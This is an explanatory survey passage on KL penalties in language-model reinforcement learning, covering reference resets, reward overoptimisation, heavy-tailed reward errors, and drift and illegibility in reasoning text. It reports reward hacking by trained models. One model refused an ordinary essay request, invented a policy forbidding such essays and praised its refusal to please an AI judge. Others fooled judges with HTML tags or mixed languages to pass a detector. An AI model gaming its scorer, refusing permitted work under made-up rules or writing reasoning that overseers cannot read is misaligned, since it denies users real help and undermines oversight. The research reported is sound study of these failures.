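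Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset*, could not reproduce SIL's benefits despite working with the original researchers for many months. In their version of the game, with small recurrent networks like the original ones, SIL reached 24.3 on German and lowered English from 32.6 to 27.7. Ordinary reinforcement learning did better, with 30.3 on German and 30.0 on English. The explanation of why SIL works centers on an imitating speaker outperforming the copy it learned from, but they could not get this to happen. They suspect a difference in the pretrained models, so SIL may depend on starting conditions that nobody has identified.

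### Moving the model back

Elastic Reset, the method that Noukhovitch and colleagues proposed, changes the model's parameters directly. The program keeps a running average $\bar\theta$ of the parameters $\theta$ alongside the model in training, and updates it after every step:

$$\bar\theta\leftarrow\eta\,\bar\theta+(1-\eta)\,\theta$$

At fixed intervals, the program performs two resets. It first replaces the model with the average, $\theta\leftarrow\bar\theta$, and then sets the average back to the pretrained parameters, $\bar\theta\leftarrow\theta_0$. If the learning algorithm uses a value function, a network that predicts future reward, the program keeps it through the resets so that the model can relearn the task quickly. Averaging and copying parameters add little computation.

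The researchers tested Elastic Reset on the translation game with transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. They trained for 50,000 steps with two resets, and ran each method five times:

| Training | German BLEU | English BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained agents | 23.8 | 36.2 |
| Listener only | 30.8 | 36.3 |
| Both agents, no protection | 33.2 | 29.6 |
| KL penalty | 33.2 | 30.8 |
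| S2P | 32.2 | 35.2 |
| SIL | 28.2 | 27.3 |
| Elastic Reset | 32.9 | 36.3 |

Elastic Reset kept the original English score and lost only 0.3 points on German. The KL penalty looks weak, but its reference was again a language model that did not receive the French sentence.

It is less clear that the method works by pulling the model back towards its pretrained state. After $n$ steps, the pretrained parameters have a weight of $\eta^n$ in the average. With $\eta = 0.99$, as used here, that weight is 37% after 100 steps and less than one part in 20,000 after 1,000. The resets came every 23,000 steps, so by each reset the average would have contained almost nothing from before the last few hundred steps. Averaging can still help by smoothing out noise in recent updates, which Noukhovitch and colleagues offer as part of their explanation. Consistent with this, leaving out the second reset made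 almost no difference in this game.

Resetting the speaker all the way to its pretrained parameters worked less well, with final scores of 32.5 for German and 33.3 for English. The listener may be part of the reason. If it keeps what it learned about the drifted English, it can continue to reward the same drift after the speaker is reset.

Two tests on language models are fairer comparisons because their KL penalties used the initial model as the reference. In the first, a 117-million-parameter GPT-2 completed film reviews and earned more reward for positive ones. Elastic Reset used a penalty coefficient of 0.001, and the standard method used 0.1. Elastic Reset's final scores were 0.611 for sentiment and 33.32 for perplexity on real reviews, compared with 0.596 and 33.45 for the standard method. These differences are within the experiment's error. The researchers argue that final scores depend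 on when training stops, so they also plotted the least drift each method achieved at each level of reward. Elastic Reset drifted less at every level. Even without a KL penalty, it matched the standard method's best results with one.

In the second test, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model learned to answer technical questions, with the same penalty coefficient of 0.02 for both methods.

| Model | Gain in reward | Perplexity on human answers | Programming problems solved at first try |
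|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 4.43 | 11.0% |
| KL penalty | 0.81 | 4.62 | 7.8% |
| KL penalty and Elastic Reset | 0.96 | 4.57 | 11.0% |

Elastic Reset preserved the model's programming score, which ordinary training lowered by over a quarter. The paper's uncertainties for the rewards (0.06 and 0.09) come from scoring the models with three reward models, and don't measure how much repeated training runs would vary. This experiment also tested adding resets to a penalty, not replacing the penalty with resets. Both tests show that the models still predicted human writing fairly well, but they can't rule out pragmatic drift because nobody was asked to interpret the models' text.

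### Moving the reference forward

Developers of reasoning models use "reset" for nearly the opposite procedure. They replace the reference with a recent copy of the model instead of moving the model back. The measured divergence then drops to zero, although the model's language hasn't changed. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), a survey, describes resetting the reference as the central idea of prolonged reinforcement learning (ProRL), a method from 2025. According to the survey, training with a fixed reference stalls after a few hundred steps because the accumulated penalty outweighs the reward.

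In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) used such resets to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, code, science questions, puzzles and instructions. They kept a KL penalty because it helped to preserve the variety of the model's outputs and made training more stable, but they set beta to only 0.0001, compared with the 0.1 that Ziegler and colleagues used for news summaries. They trained in eight successive runs. When scores fell or stopped improving, they reset both the reference and the optimiser, which stores information about recent updates.

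According to the formula for the optimal policy, such a small beta should not cause a stall. On problems the reference can sometimes solve, the optimal policy would almost always give a correct answer. The stall therefore seems to come from how real networks train. Liu and colleagues report that the divergence sometimes spiked as progress stopped, and that extending the first run caused scores on programming problems to drop sharply. After a reset, scores began to improve again.

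The final model scored 14.7% higher than the original on mathematics, 13.9% higher on code and 54.8% higher on logic puzzles. These gains came from the whole recipe, which also added training data, changed the reward, sampled more answers per problem and let the model write longer text. The researchers did not test resetting the reference without also resetting the optimiser, so the recovery after the first run may also have had more than one cause.

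For language drift, the cost of these resets is that a penalty on each round no longer limits the total. If every round reaches its optimum, $k$ rounds have the same effect as one round with beta divided by $k$. The earlier example with clear English, vague English and a one-in-a-million private code shows how the change builds up at $\beta=0.1$:

| Round | Share of private code | Divergence from latest reference (nats) | Divergence from original model (nats) |
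|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003% | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.07% | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 1.3% | 0.03 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 21% | 0.41 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 84% | 0.91 | 11.3 |
| 6 | 99% | 0.13 | 13.6 |

The model moves less than one nat from its latest reference in each round, so the penalty never exceeds 0.1 points of reward. Yet after six rounds the model uses the code almost exclusively. The total divergence approaches $\ln(10^6)\approx 13.8$ nats, and it would approach 20.7 nats for a code with an original probability of one in a billion. Only the rarity of the best-rewarded message limits the total divergence, and beta affects only how many rounds the model takes to reach that limit.

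The private code wins in this example because it earns more reward. *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization* (Bai, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analyses the case in which an answer is either right or wrong. Each ideal round then adds $1/\beta$ to the logarithm of the odds of success. At the paper's recommended $\beta$ of 0.30, a model that starts with a 1% success rate would reach 22% after one round, 89% after two and 99.6% after three. Correct responses would keep their original proportions to one another, as they do after a single round.

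Real training is noisier, and a moving reference does not correct the noise. Suppose chance shifts the log-odds between "punk" and "child" by 0.5 per round, in a random direction, and both words earn the same reward. A fixed reference keeps pulling the odds back to their original value. If the reference moves after every round, each shift is built into the new reference, so the shifts accumulate. After 100 rounds, the log-odds have typically moved by $0.5\times\sqrt{100}=5$, which multiplies or divides the odds by about 150, and the typical change keeps growing with more rounds.

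Bai and colleagues acknowledge that their method controls each update but lets the model move away from the initial model over many updates. In seven comparisons on models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, their method scored up to 2.58 percentage points higher on mathematics than a version of GRPO. Neither method had a penalty towards the initial model, so the comparisons don't show how much such a penalty would reduce accuracy. A developer could use two penalties at once, one towards a recent reference to steady the updates and one towards the initial model to limit total drift.

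Neither study tested whether people could still follow the models' reasoning. But in the third of Liu and colleagues' eight runs, the responses suddenly grew longer, mainly because the model repeated its answers and failed to stop. The small KL penalty had not prevented this, so the researchers changed the reward to penalise responses that did not end properly.

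## When does a KL penalty fail to stop a flawed reward being exploited?

The reward in language training usually stands in for something harder to measure. In a referential game, the trained listener's success stands in for whether a person would understand the message. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the score comes from a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two responses people would prefer. Listeners and reward models both make mistakes, and training can raise the reward by exploiting those mistakes as well as by improving the messages. Researchers call this exploitation reward hacking or overoptimisation.

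A KL penalty should help by keeping the model close to the kind of text the scorer learned from, where the scorer's errors are probably smallest. It was still the most popular safeguard of its type in 2026, according to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). But *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out that the penalty limits how much a model changes, not the direction of the change. It fails when a small change is enough for the model to exploit the scorer's errors.

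### A trusted scorer and its imitation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the exploitation of flawed rewards using models from the GPT-3 series. Human judgements at every stage of training would have cost too much, so they replaced people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. They used 90,000 of its comparisons between responses to train smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Then they optimised a language model for a proxy's score and tracked the gold score.

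They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the language model writes $n$ responses and a program keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell while the proxy score kept rising. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, these curves fitted the gold score well:

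$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(a-b\ln d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the method and the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, or about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$, or about 10 nats. The whole gain in gold score disappears at four times the divergence where the score peaks under the first formula, and at about 7.4 times under the second.

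Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores. A larger language model did not reach its peak at a noticeably different divergence.

Most of these runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added penalties of various strengths, the gold score at any given divergence stayed the same. The penalty only made training settle at a smaller divergence, as stopping early would. It raised the proxy score at a given divergence, however, which widened the gap between the two scores. The researchers warn that this result may depend heavily on training settings. Their algorithm also limited how far each update could move the model, even in the runs without a penalty.

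### What later experiments confirmed and revised

The same pattern appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, and found that the reinforcement learning formula fitted those results too. Correcting for a bias towards long answers did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

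Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, repeated the gold-and-proxy design with newer models. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, and they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on scores from a 14-billion-parameter proxy. At every KL coefficient they tried (0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1), the model exploited the proxy much as it did without a penalty.

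By contrast, *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports cases in which a penalty helped a great deal. In one, a 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained on school mathematics using scores from a weak AI judge. Its true accuracy was 37.5% before training, 1.9% after training without a penalty and 55.5% after training with one. A smaller model trained in this way without a penalty learned to fool the judge by adding brackets and HTML tags.

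This does not contradict Gao and colleagues, since stopping the unpenalised run early might also have rescued it. A second experiment in the same paper is a closer test because every run stopped early, based on its win rate during training. On general instructions, a 3-billion-parameter model beat reference answers 44.2% of the time without a penalty and 52.8% with one. So adding a penalty can sometimes do better than early stopping alone, though the researchers had searched for the best penalty strength.

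The penalty lowered performance when the reward was more reliable. When a program, rather than an AI judge, checked the mathematics answers, a 0.5-billion-parameter model scored 52.1% without the penalty and 44.2% with it.

### The heavy-tail argument

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that a KL penalty can fail completely if a scorer occasionally makes enormous errors. The name refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Their argument has four premises:

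1. The reward is $U=V+X$, where $V$ is the true value of a response and $X$ is the scorer's error.
2. On the reference model's responses, the errors make the reward heavy-tailed. This means that the probability of a reward above $x$ falls more slowly than $e^{-sx}$ for every positive $s$, however small.
3. The true value $V$ is light-tailed, so extremely good responses are much rarer than extremely overrated ones.
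4. The reward depends only on the finished text, and a language model can give any finished text whatever probability it likes.

So for any target reward and any KL limit above zero, some policy reaches the target while staying within the limit. As the divergence shrinks towards zero, the average true value of such a policy's responses approaches the reference model's.

The proof constructs such a policy. Choose a high threshold $t$ and raise the share of responses that score above $t$ to $c/t$, leaving the relative proportions on each side of the threshold unchanged. Each of these responses scores more than $t$, so together they raise the average by at least about $c$. If $q$ is their original share, the divergence is roughly

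$$\frac{c}{t}\,\ln\frac{c}{t\,q}$$

With a heavy tail, $\ln(1/q)$ grows more slowly than $t$, so the divergence goes to zero as the threshold rises.

For a numerical case, suppose that the probability of a score above $x$ is $x^{-3}$ for $x\ge 1$. The average score is then 1.5 and the standard deviation 0.87. With $c=10$, the construction gives:

| Threshold | Original share above it | New share | Gain in average score | KL divergence (nats) | Largest gain at this KL if scores were normal |
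|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | one in a million | 10% | 14.9 | 1.06 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | one in a billion | 1% | 15.0 | 0.15 | 0.48 |
| 10,000 | one in a trillion | 0.1% | 15.0 | 0.020 | 0.17 |
| 1,000,000 | one in $10^{18}$ | 0.001% | 15.0 | 0.0003 | 0.02 |

In the third row, the gain is 15 points and the penalty at $\beta=0.1$ is only 0.002. If all the extreme scores are errors on responses of average quality, users gain nothing. A larger $\beta$ does not solve the problem, because the normalising constant $Z$ in the formula for the optimal policy is infinite for any heavy-tailed reward. This means that no policy is best and a more extreme one always scores higher.

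Light tails give different results, as the last column shows. For normally distributed scores with standard deviation $\sigma$, the gain at a divergence of $K$ cannot exceed $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, so a small divergence allows only a small gain. If the errors are also independent of true value, part of the gain is in true value. Suppose $V$ and $X$ are independent and normal, each with a standard deviation of 1. At $\beta=0.5$, the optimal policy raises the reward by 4 points at a divergence of 4 nats, and 2 of those points are true value. Kwa and colleagues prove that, with light-tailed independent errors and no upper limit on true value, weakening the penalty raises true value without limit.

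The theorem for heavy tails shows that bad policies exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. In the second row of the table, the exploited responses make up one in a billion of the reference model's outputs, so a run of two million samples would probably never include one. Kwa and colleagues think reward and divergence are more likely to both grow during training, which could still produce real gains.

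### How heavy are the tails of real reward models?

Kwa and colleagues measured the scores of two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's scores on 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model were approximately normal. The Pythia-based model's scores on random strings of tokens also looked normal. Starling's scores on random strings were harder to classify, but a chat model is a more realistic reference than random text.

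Sampling rarely reaches the far end of a distribution, so they also searched for strings that Starling would overrate. A policy that used the best string they found 1% of the time would diverge from the Llama model by 13.35 nats and gain only about 0.026 points of reward, which is far less reward for the divergence than in the table above. However, their search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, and later reward models might behave differently.

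A reward with light-tailed errors can still be exploited if those errors depend on the quality of the response. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which a scorer is accurate about very good and very bad responses but makes large random errors on ordinary ones. Choosing only the highest-scoring responses then favours ordinary ones that the scorer has overrated, and the true value of the chosen responses stops improving.

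They suspect that this kind of dependence explains the falling gold scores in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, who gave a similar explanation themselves. If the proxy's errors were ordinary independent noise, the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy score but never fall. A fall suggests that the model has reached responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, a proxy might learn that longer answers are better because they were better in its training examples, and keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

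### What a small divergence can hide

A referential game that pays 1 for success and 0 for failure has no extreme rewards, so the heavy-tail argument does not apply. A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, also limits how much the speaker's success with any fixed listener can change:

$$\big|\,\text{success}(\pi)-\text{success}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\,\big|\le\sqrt{K/2}$$

Here $K$ is the average divergence per message from a reference that receives the same inputs. A person who does not adapt to the speaker counts as a fixed listener, so the inequality does guarantee some intelligibility, but very little at practical settings. $K$ must be no more than 0.005 nats to ensure that people's success falls by at most 5 percentage points. At 0.5 nats, success could fall by 50 points, and from 2 nats upwards the inequality guarantees nothing. Ziegler and colleagues' target for short story continuations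 was 10 nats.

The guarantee is so weak partly because a few words can decide what a message means. Suppose the reference would write "not" at some point with 99% probability, and the trained model always leaves it out. This adds about 4.6 nats of divergence, or less than 0.005 nats per token over a 1,000-token response. A typical target of 0.1 nats per token would allow more than 20 such reversals. Gao and colleagues make the more general point that very small, well-aimed changes can substantially alter behaviour within a small KL budget, while other changes increase divergence without affecting any score.

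A low average divergence can also hide a code that the model uses on only a few prompts. Suppose a model answers one prompt in every thousand with a code that its reference model gives a one-in-a-million probability, and otherwise matches the reference. Its average divergence is only 0.014 nats. With a fixed beta, the penalty on that one prompt is still based on the full 13.8 nats, so using the code rarely does not make it more attractive. But a developer who watches only the average would miss the code, and a controller that adjusts beta to reach a target average would probably loosen the penalty.

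A KL penalty can preserve tricks that the reference model already uses. If a flawed checker accepts both honest answers and tricks, the optimal policy under the penalty keeps them in the same proportions as the reference. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) found a case in which training without a penalty suppressed the tricks, and adding one with a coefficient of 0.3 lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. Under other conditions in the same study, training ended with the model producing only tricks, and staying near the reference would presumably have helped.

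### Better scorers

One reply to these problems is to improve the reward, but the returns diminish quickly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, modelled how the true gain depends on both the number of comparisons, $M$, and the permitted divergence, $K$. It grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\;K)}$$

Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles $\ln M$, which raises the achievable gain by only about 41%. The formula also suggests that the KL budget should grow with $\ln M$, since a model that exceeds that budget mostly exploits the scorer's errors. Gao and colleagues' curves did not clearly relate the budget to the amount of data. The theory assumes independent, normally distributed true rewards, but the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model.

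More capable judges can fail in ways that are harder to notice. Liu and colleagues found that larger judges without written reasoning only delayed the exploitation. A Llama model also exploited judges that reasoned before scoring and had learned from the gold judge's own reasoning. The gold score kept rising, so the problem seemed solved until the researchers read the responses. Asked for an essay on good habits, the trained model refused, made up a policy forbidding such essays, and added a note praising its refusal. It used this strategy consistently in the about 100 examples they inspected.

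The strategy also worked on another judge, GPT-4.1. On the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard benchmark, the model scored 89.6%, more than Gemini 2.5. These runs had no KL penalty, so they do not show how well one would have worked. They do show a weakness in the gold-and-proxy design, since a rising gold score does not necessarily mean that people would be satisfied. The responses were also readable English, so a measure of fluency would not have detected the problem.

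When several scorers are combined, a policy gains less from exploiting an error that only one of them makes. Aouad and colleagues cite earlier work in which ensembles of reward models, and methods that give uncertain responses lower scores, reduced overoptimisation. The reasoning resembles the case for training with several partners and has the same limit, because the policy can still gain from an error that all the scorers share.

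### Other penalties

A different divergence can close the gap that heavy tails open. The Rényi divergence of order 2 is

$$D_2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\ln\sum_m\frac{\pi(m)^2}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(m)}$$

Squaring $\pi(m)$ makes the sum very large when a model uses a message far more often than its reference does. For the four policies in the table above, this divergence is 9.2, 11.5, 13.8 and 18.4 nats, rising as the KL divergence falls. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that a fixed Rényi budget of any order above 1 prevents unlimited reward inflation for a broad class of tails. The power-law tail in the table is outside that class, but order 2 still limits the gain there because the scores have a finite variance. But such a penalty also strongly discourages every message that is rare under the reference, including correct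 answers.

Gradient regularisation penalises the squared size of the reward's gradient instead of distance from a reference model. It steers training towards parameters where small changes barely affect the reward, on the theory that a scorer's mistakes tend to form narrow peaks. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports 67.8% accuracy with this method in the experiment with the weak mathematics judge, compared with 55.5% with a KL penalty. The theory behind the method assumes continuous actions rather than words, and the researchers acknowledge that the method could favour a mistake that is broad and flat. It also does not keep a model's language close to the original.

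The same paper also reports evidence in favor of moving the reference. By the gold model's scores, a 1-billion-parameter model's summaries of Reddit posts beat the human-written ones 62.2% of the time with a fixed reference and 78.1% of the time when the reference was periodically reset. No fixed beta did as well as the resets, even though the formula for the optimum implies that resetting is equivalent to using a smaller beta. The researchers attribute the difference to the path training took, which reached flatter regions after each reset.

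In image generators, a reference that follows the model too closely permits repeated drift and can increase reward hacking, as Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*. They keep a moving reference for learning but add a KL penalty towards the original pretrained model, and adjust the penalty's strength according to the reward.

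Early stopping needs no new penalty, but it needs a reliable signal of when to stop. The proxy score is unreliable because it can keep rising while true quality falls, and a plateau in the score does not mean that quality has levelled off. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) therefore calls for separate evidence of quality that the training process cannot influence. In a language game, tests with people or an independently trained listener could provide this evidence.

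### Does anchoring preserve behaviour?

Whether or not it stops exploitation, a KL penalty should preserve what the reference model already does well. Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, using supervised fine-tuning so that there was no reward to exploit. They trained two 3-billion-parameter chat models on mathematics or programming solutions, then measured unrelated behaviour such as refusing harmful requests, telling the truth and following instructions. The table covers 112 comparisons with the original models. A behaviour counts as shifted or unchanged only if the evidence was clear by a margin of 5 percentage points, and otherwise as uncertain.

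| KL coefficient | Average change (percentage points) | Shifted | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.68 | 32 | 33 |
| 0.05 | 4.26 | 33 | 30 |
| 0.10 | 3.80 | 27 | 35 |
| 0.50 | 2.29 | 13 | 46 |

The strongest penalty halved the average change, while the weakest made little difference. The penalty also reversed improvements as well as damage. Elcock and colleagues doubt that early stopping would be enough, because much of the change had already happened by the time the models learned the task. They ran each configuration only once, so small differences between neighbouring rows may be due to chance.

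Models trained by reinforcement learning changed by 1.53 points on average across four models, compared with 4.96 for ordinary fine-tuning on the same tasks. The reinforcement learning runs used a KL coefficient of only 0.005. The study had no reinforcement learning run without a penalty, so its results don't show how much of the difference came from the penalty and how much from the training method.

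## Does reinforcement learning make the reasoning text of language models drift?

Reinforcement learning has made some language models' reasoning harder for outsiders to follow, but researchers disagree about how often this happens. In the most direct comparison, by Sullivan and Koller, it happened to two of three small models. Sullivan and Koller apparently trained the models without a KL penalty, which many developers of reasoning models have stopped using.

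### A message with one reader

A reasoning model responds to a question $x$ by writing some reasoning $z$ and then an answer $y$. If a correct answer earns 1 and any other answer earns 0, the expected reward is the model's probability of reaching the correct answer $y^*$:

$$\pi(y^*\mid x)=\sum_z \pi(z\mid x)\,\pi(y^*\mid x,z)$$

The first factor describes the model as a speaker, and the second describes it as a listener that reads its own text. Training changes both at once, so they can adapt to each other, as any pair trained together can. If the model starts to write "the cost of the dog" when it means the price of grooming the dog, it loses no reward as long as its later steps use the phrase in the same sense. No other partner is there to misunderstand the phrase, so the model lacks the incentive that community regularisation relies on.

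The comparison with a referential game is imperfect. Here the speaker and listener share all their parameters and start with the same English, so they have no early misunderstandings to settle by changing it. The listener also sees the question, and if it can work out the answer from the question alone, mistakes in the text go unpenalized.

Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind, therefore measure two properties of reasoning text. Legibility is whether a person can follow the text, and coverage is whether it contains all the reasoning a person would need to produce the same answer. Language drift mainly threatens legibility, though text in perfect English can still lack coverage.

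### Why developers dropped the penalty

GRPO, the algorithm behind many reasoning models, originally included a KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025), an influential variant from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, removed it. The paper briefly argues that a model learning to reason at length can move far from its starting point, so the restriction "is not necessary". DAPO also checks answers with a fixed rule instead of a reward model, which removes one traditional reason for the penalty, the risk that the model will exploit the reward model, but neither argument concerns readability.

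DAPO brought a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to 50% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 30% for ordinary GRPO. The paper divides those 20 points among five other changes and gives no separate figure for removing the KL penalty, so it doesn't show how keeping the penalty would have affected the score.

The algorithm still limits each update by clipping, which stops rewarding a change in a token's probability once the change passes a set ratio. This slows drift but doesn't limit the total. The usual limit is 20%, but DAPO raised the upper limit to 28% so that rare tokens could become common more quickly. If every round of training pushed a token to the 28% limit, a one-in-a-million token would reach a probability of one half after about 53 rounds, compared with 72 under the usual limit.

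The DAPO team found that very long responses often contained gibberish and repeated words. GRPO penalised these patterns too weakly because each token in a long response counted for less than one in a short response. The team gave all tokens equal weight, which made training more stable.

Later work followed DAPO in dropping the KL penalty, including *UloRL* (2025), a method for very long responses, and *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026). *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) warns that a model trained without the penalty may drift into incoherent or irrelevant text, but presents this as a risk, not a finding.

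Other developers kept a very small penalty. DeepSeek used a coefficient of 0.001 for its R1 models and replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). At that coefficient, always using a private code that had a one-in-a-million probability under the reference model would lower the reward by only 0.014. A 1.4-percentage-point increase in the success rate would offset this penalty, even before the reference was first replaced.

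### Language mixing in DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek trained its first reasoning model, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning to a base model that had only been pretrained. The model was rewarded for correct answers and for following a required format, but not for how it worded its reasoning. During training, its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one response.

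DeepSeek attributes the mixing to the base model's pretraining on several languages, especially those two. A correct step earns the same reward in either language, and the KL penalty would do little to prevent a switch that is already fairly likely under the base model. Sullivan and Koller doubt that mixing is language drift, since bilingual people do it too. Even so, a reader who knows only one of the languages can't follow part of the reasoning.

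For the next model, R1, DeepSeek first trained the base model on thousands of examples of conversational, readable reasoning. It then added a language-consistency reward during reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{language}}=\frac{\text{number of words in the target language}}{\text{number of words}}$$

DeepSeek reports that this reward slightly lowered performance, but kept it because people preferred the more readable text. R1 had both the examples and the reward, so its better readability may come as much from the examples as from the reward. The formula also counts words without checking what they mean, so a response that used every English word in a private sense would still receive the full reward.

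### How a model can satisfy a language detector

In *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the drawbacks of language rewards more fully. They trained Qwen3 base models to solve mathematics problems in French, Portuguese, Japanese, Korean and Thai. The table gives averages over the five languages for the 8-billion-parameter model on the harder of two benchmarks. The last column counts responses that were correct and had at least 90% of their steps in the language of the question.

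| What the reward included | Correct answers | Steps in the question's language | Correct and consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 40.0% | 7.3% | 0.1% |
| Also a bonus for responding in the question's language | 31.8% | 98.2% | 30.2% |
| Also a language reward and a judge's score (M-Thinker) | 38.8% | 93.6% | 34.0% |
| Also a bonus for meeting a gradually rising language target | 38.3% | 97.6% | 37.1% |

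When rewarded only for correct answers, the model reasoned mostly in English. The simple bonus changed the language but lowered accuracy by 8 points. The gradual method, which the researchers propose, lowered it by less than 2. It first required 10% of the steps to be in the question's language, then raised the requirement to 95% as the model met it. This method also began from different supervised examples, but the schedule itself mattered. When the researchers replaced it with a reward for using as much of the language as possible, the model switched faster but was less accurate throughout. The accuracy lost in making reasoning readable therefore depends partly on how developers train for it.

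The M-Thinker row shows a different problem. In this method, which Wang and colleagues reproduced from earlier work, a language detector checks the whole response, and a stronger model judges how well the reasoning aligns with reasoning in English. For one Thai problem, the trained model mixed Thai, Chinese and English and reached the correct answer, 202. The detector classified the response as Thai with a probability of 99.99995%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model used its stronger English and Chinese reasoning to score well with the judge, and included enough Thai to pass the detector.

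They print only one such response in full, but it doesn't seem to be an isolated case. When they raised the required share of steps in the right language from 80% to 95%, M-Thinker's rate of correct and consistent responses fell from 38.2% to 22.9%, while the gradual method's fell only from 37.9% to 34.3%.

Their own method checks the language line by line, so a model could have exploited it in a similar way, by putting its English into one long line and keeping the others in Thai. The researchers checked for this using a model that had played no part in the training reward, which is more convincing than reusing the same detector. They gave it the longest line of each response, and it found mixed language in at most 1.6% of these lines.

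The study also provides some direct evidence that KL penalties hold a model's language in place, as they are designed to. The researchers wanted the model to switch to the new language, but a penalty towards the initial model slowed the switch, so they moved the reference forward whenever the divergence grew too large. Removing both the penalty and the reference updates substantially lowered performance.

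### How common is illegible reasoning?

A 2025 paper by Arun Jose reported that leading reasoning models sometimes write passages that make no sense to people. According to Sullivan and Koller's summary, removing those passages considerably harmed performance, which suggests that the models were using them.

Part of that evidence did not replicate. Anyone can run DeepSeek's R1, and Jose got its responses through a hosting company called Targon. In *r1 cot illegibility revisited*, the blogger nostalgebraist repeated the experiment with another host, Novita. In both versions, R1 answered the same 100 difficult science questions three times each, and GPT-4o scored how illegible the reasoning was. The average score fell from 4.3 with Targon to 2.3 with Novita. About 20% of the Targon responses scored 7 or more, and no Novita response scored above 5.

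The Novita responses were also more accurate, with 40.5% fully correct compared with 36.6%. The gap was wider on the questions that had produced the least legible reasoning, where 78% of the Targon answers were wrong, compared with 48% of Novita's. So the gibberish probably came from a faulty installation and not from the model's training. Jose replied that the rerun was convincing and that the paper does not support some of its claims. Jose still thinks that models may benefit somewhat from illegible text, even if clearer reasoning would serve them better.

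Another post, *What counts as illegible reasoning?*, also describes difficulty reproducing illegible reasoning in open models and discusses the limits of using language models to judge it.

The examples from OpenAI's models are harder to dismiss. Participants in a discussion of the essay *the unintelligibility is ours notes on chain of thought* quote phrases from o3 such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". One cites a study in which o3 used the word "overshadow" up to 60,000 times as often as it appears in ordinary web text. Participants also discuss the system card of a later model, GPT-5.3-Codex, which reports that 0.55% of the model's reasoning tokens were in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5, and that the foreign words often make sense in context.

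The participants disagree about the cause. Some think that training on outcomes changes what words mean unless developers intervene, and that the more readable models were trained on the text of their reasoning. Others point out that models from many other companies, some more capable than o3, write something close to ordinary English. They think o3 had an unusually poor starting point or training process.

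Neither side has enough information to settle the question, because developers rarely disclose everything they did to a model's reasoning text. According to one participant, Anthropic has said that it stopped rewarding this text directly from Claude 4.5 onwards, but those models first learned from the reasoning of older models that had received such rewards. The readability of their reasoning could therefore support either view.

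The o3 case may combine two problems, semantic drift and repetition. A participant who worked on a study of o3 says that samples from before its safety training mostly lacked the endless repetition but already used some words in new senses. If so, reinforcement learning for capabilities caused the drift, and later training made the text more repetitive. But other participants found the early samples much harder to read than the reasoning of other companies' models.

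Comparing finished models can't separate these causes either. Roytburg and colleagues found low legibility among the most accurate and the most efficient of their 12 models, but those models differed in much more than their amount of reinforcement learning. Legibility still matters for oversight, because the study's legibility score predicted how well weak models could check reasoning in mathematics and logic, though it was less predictive for reasoning that depended on facts.

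### The same models trained in two ways

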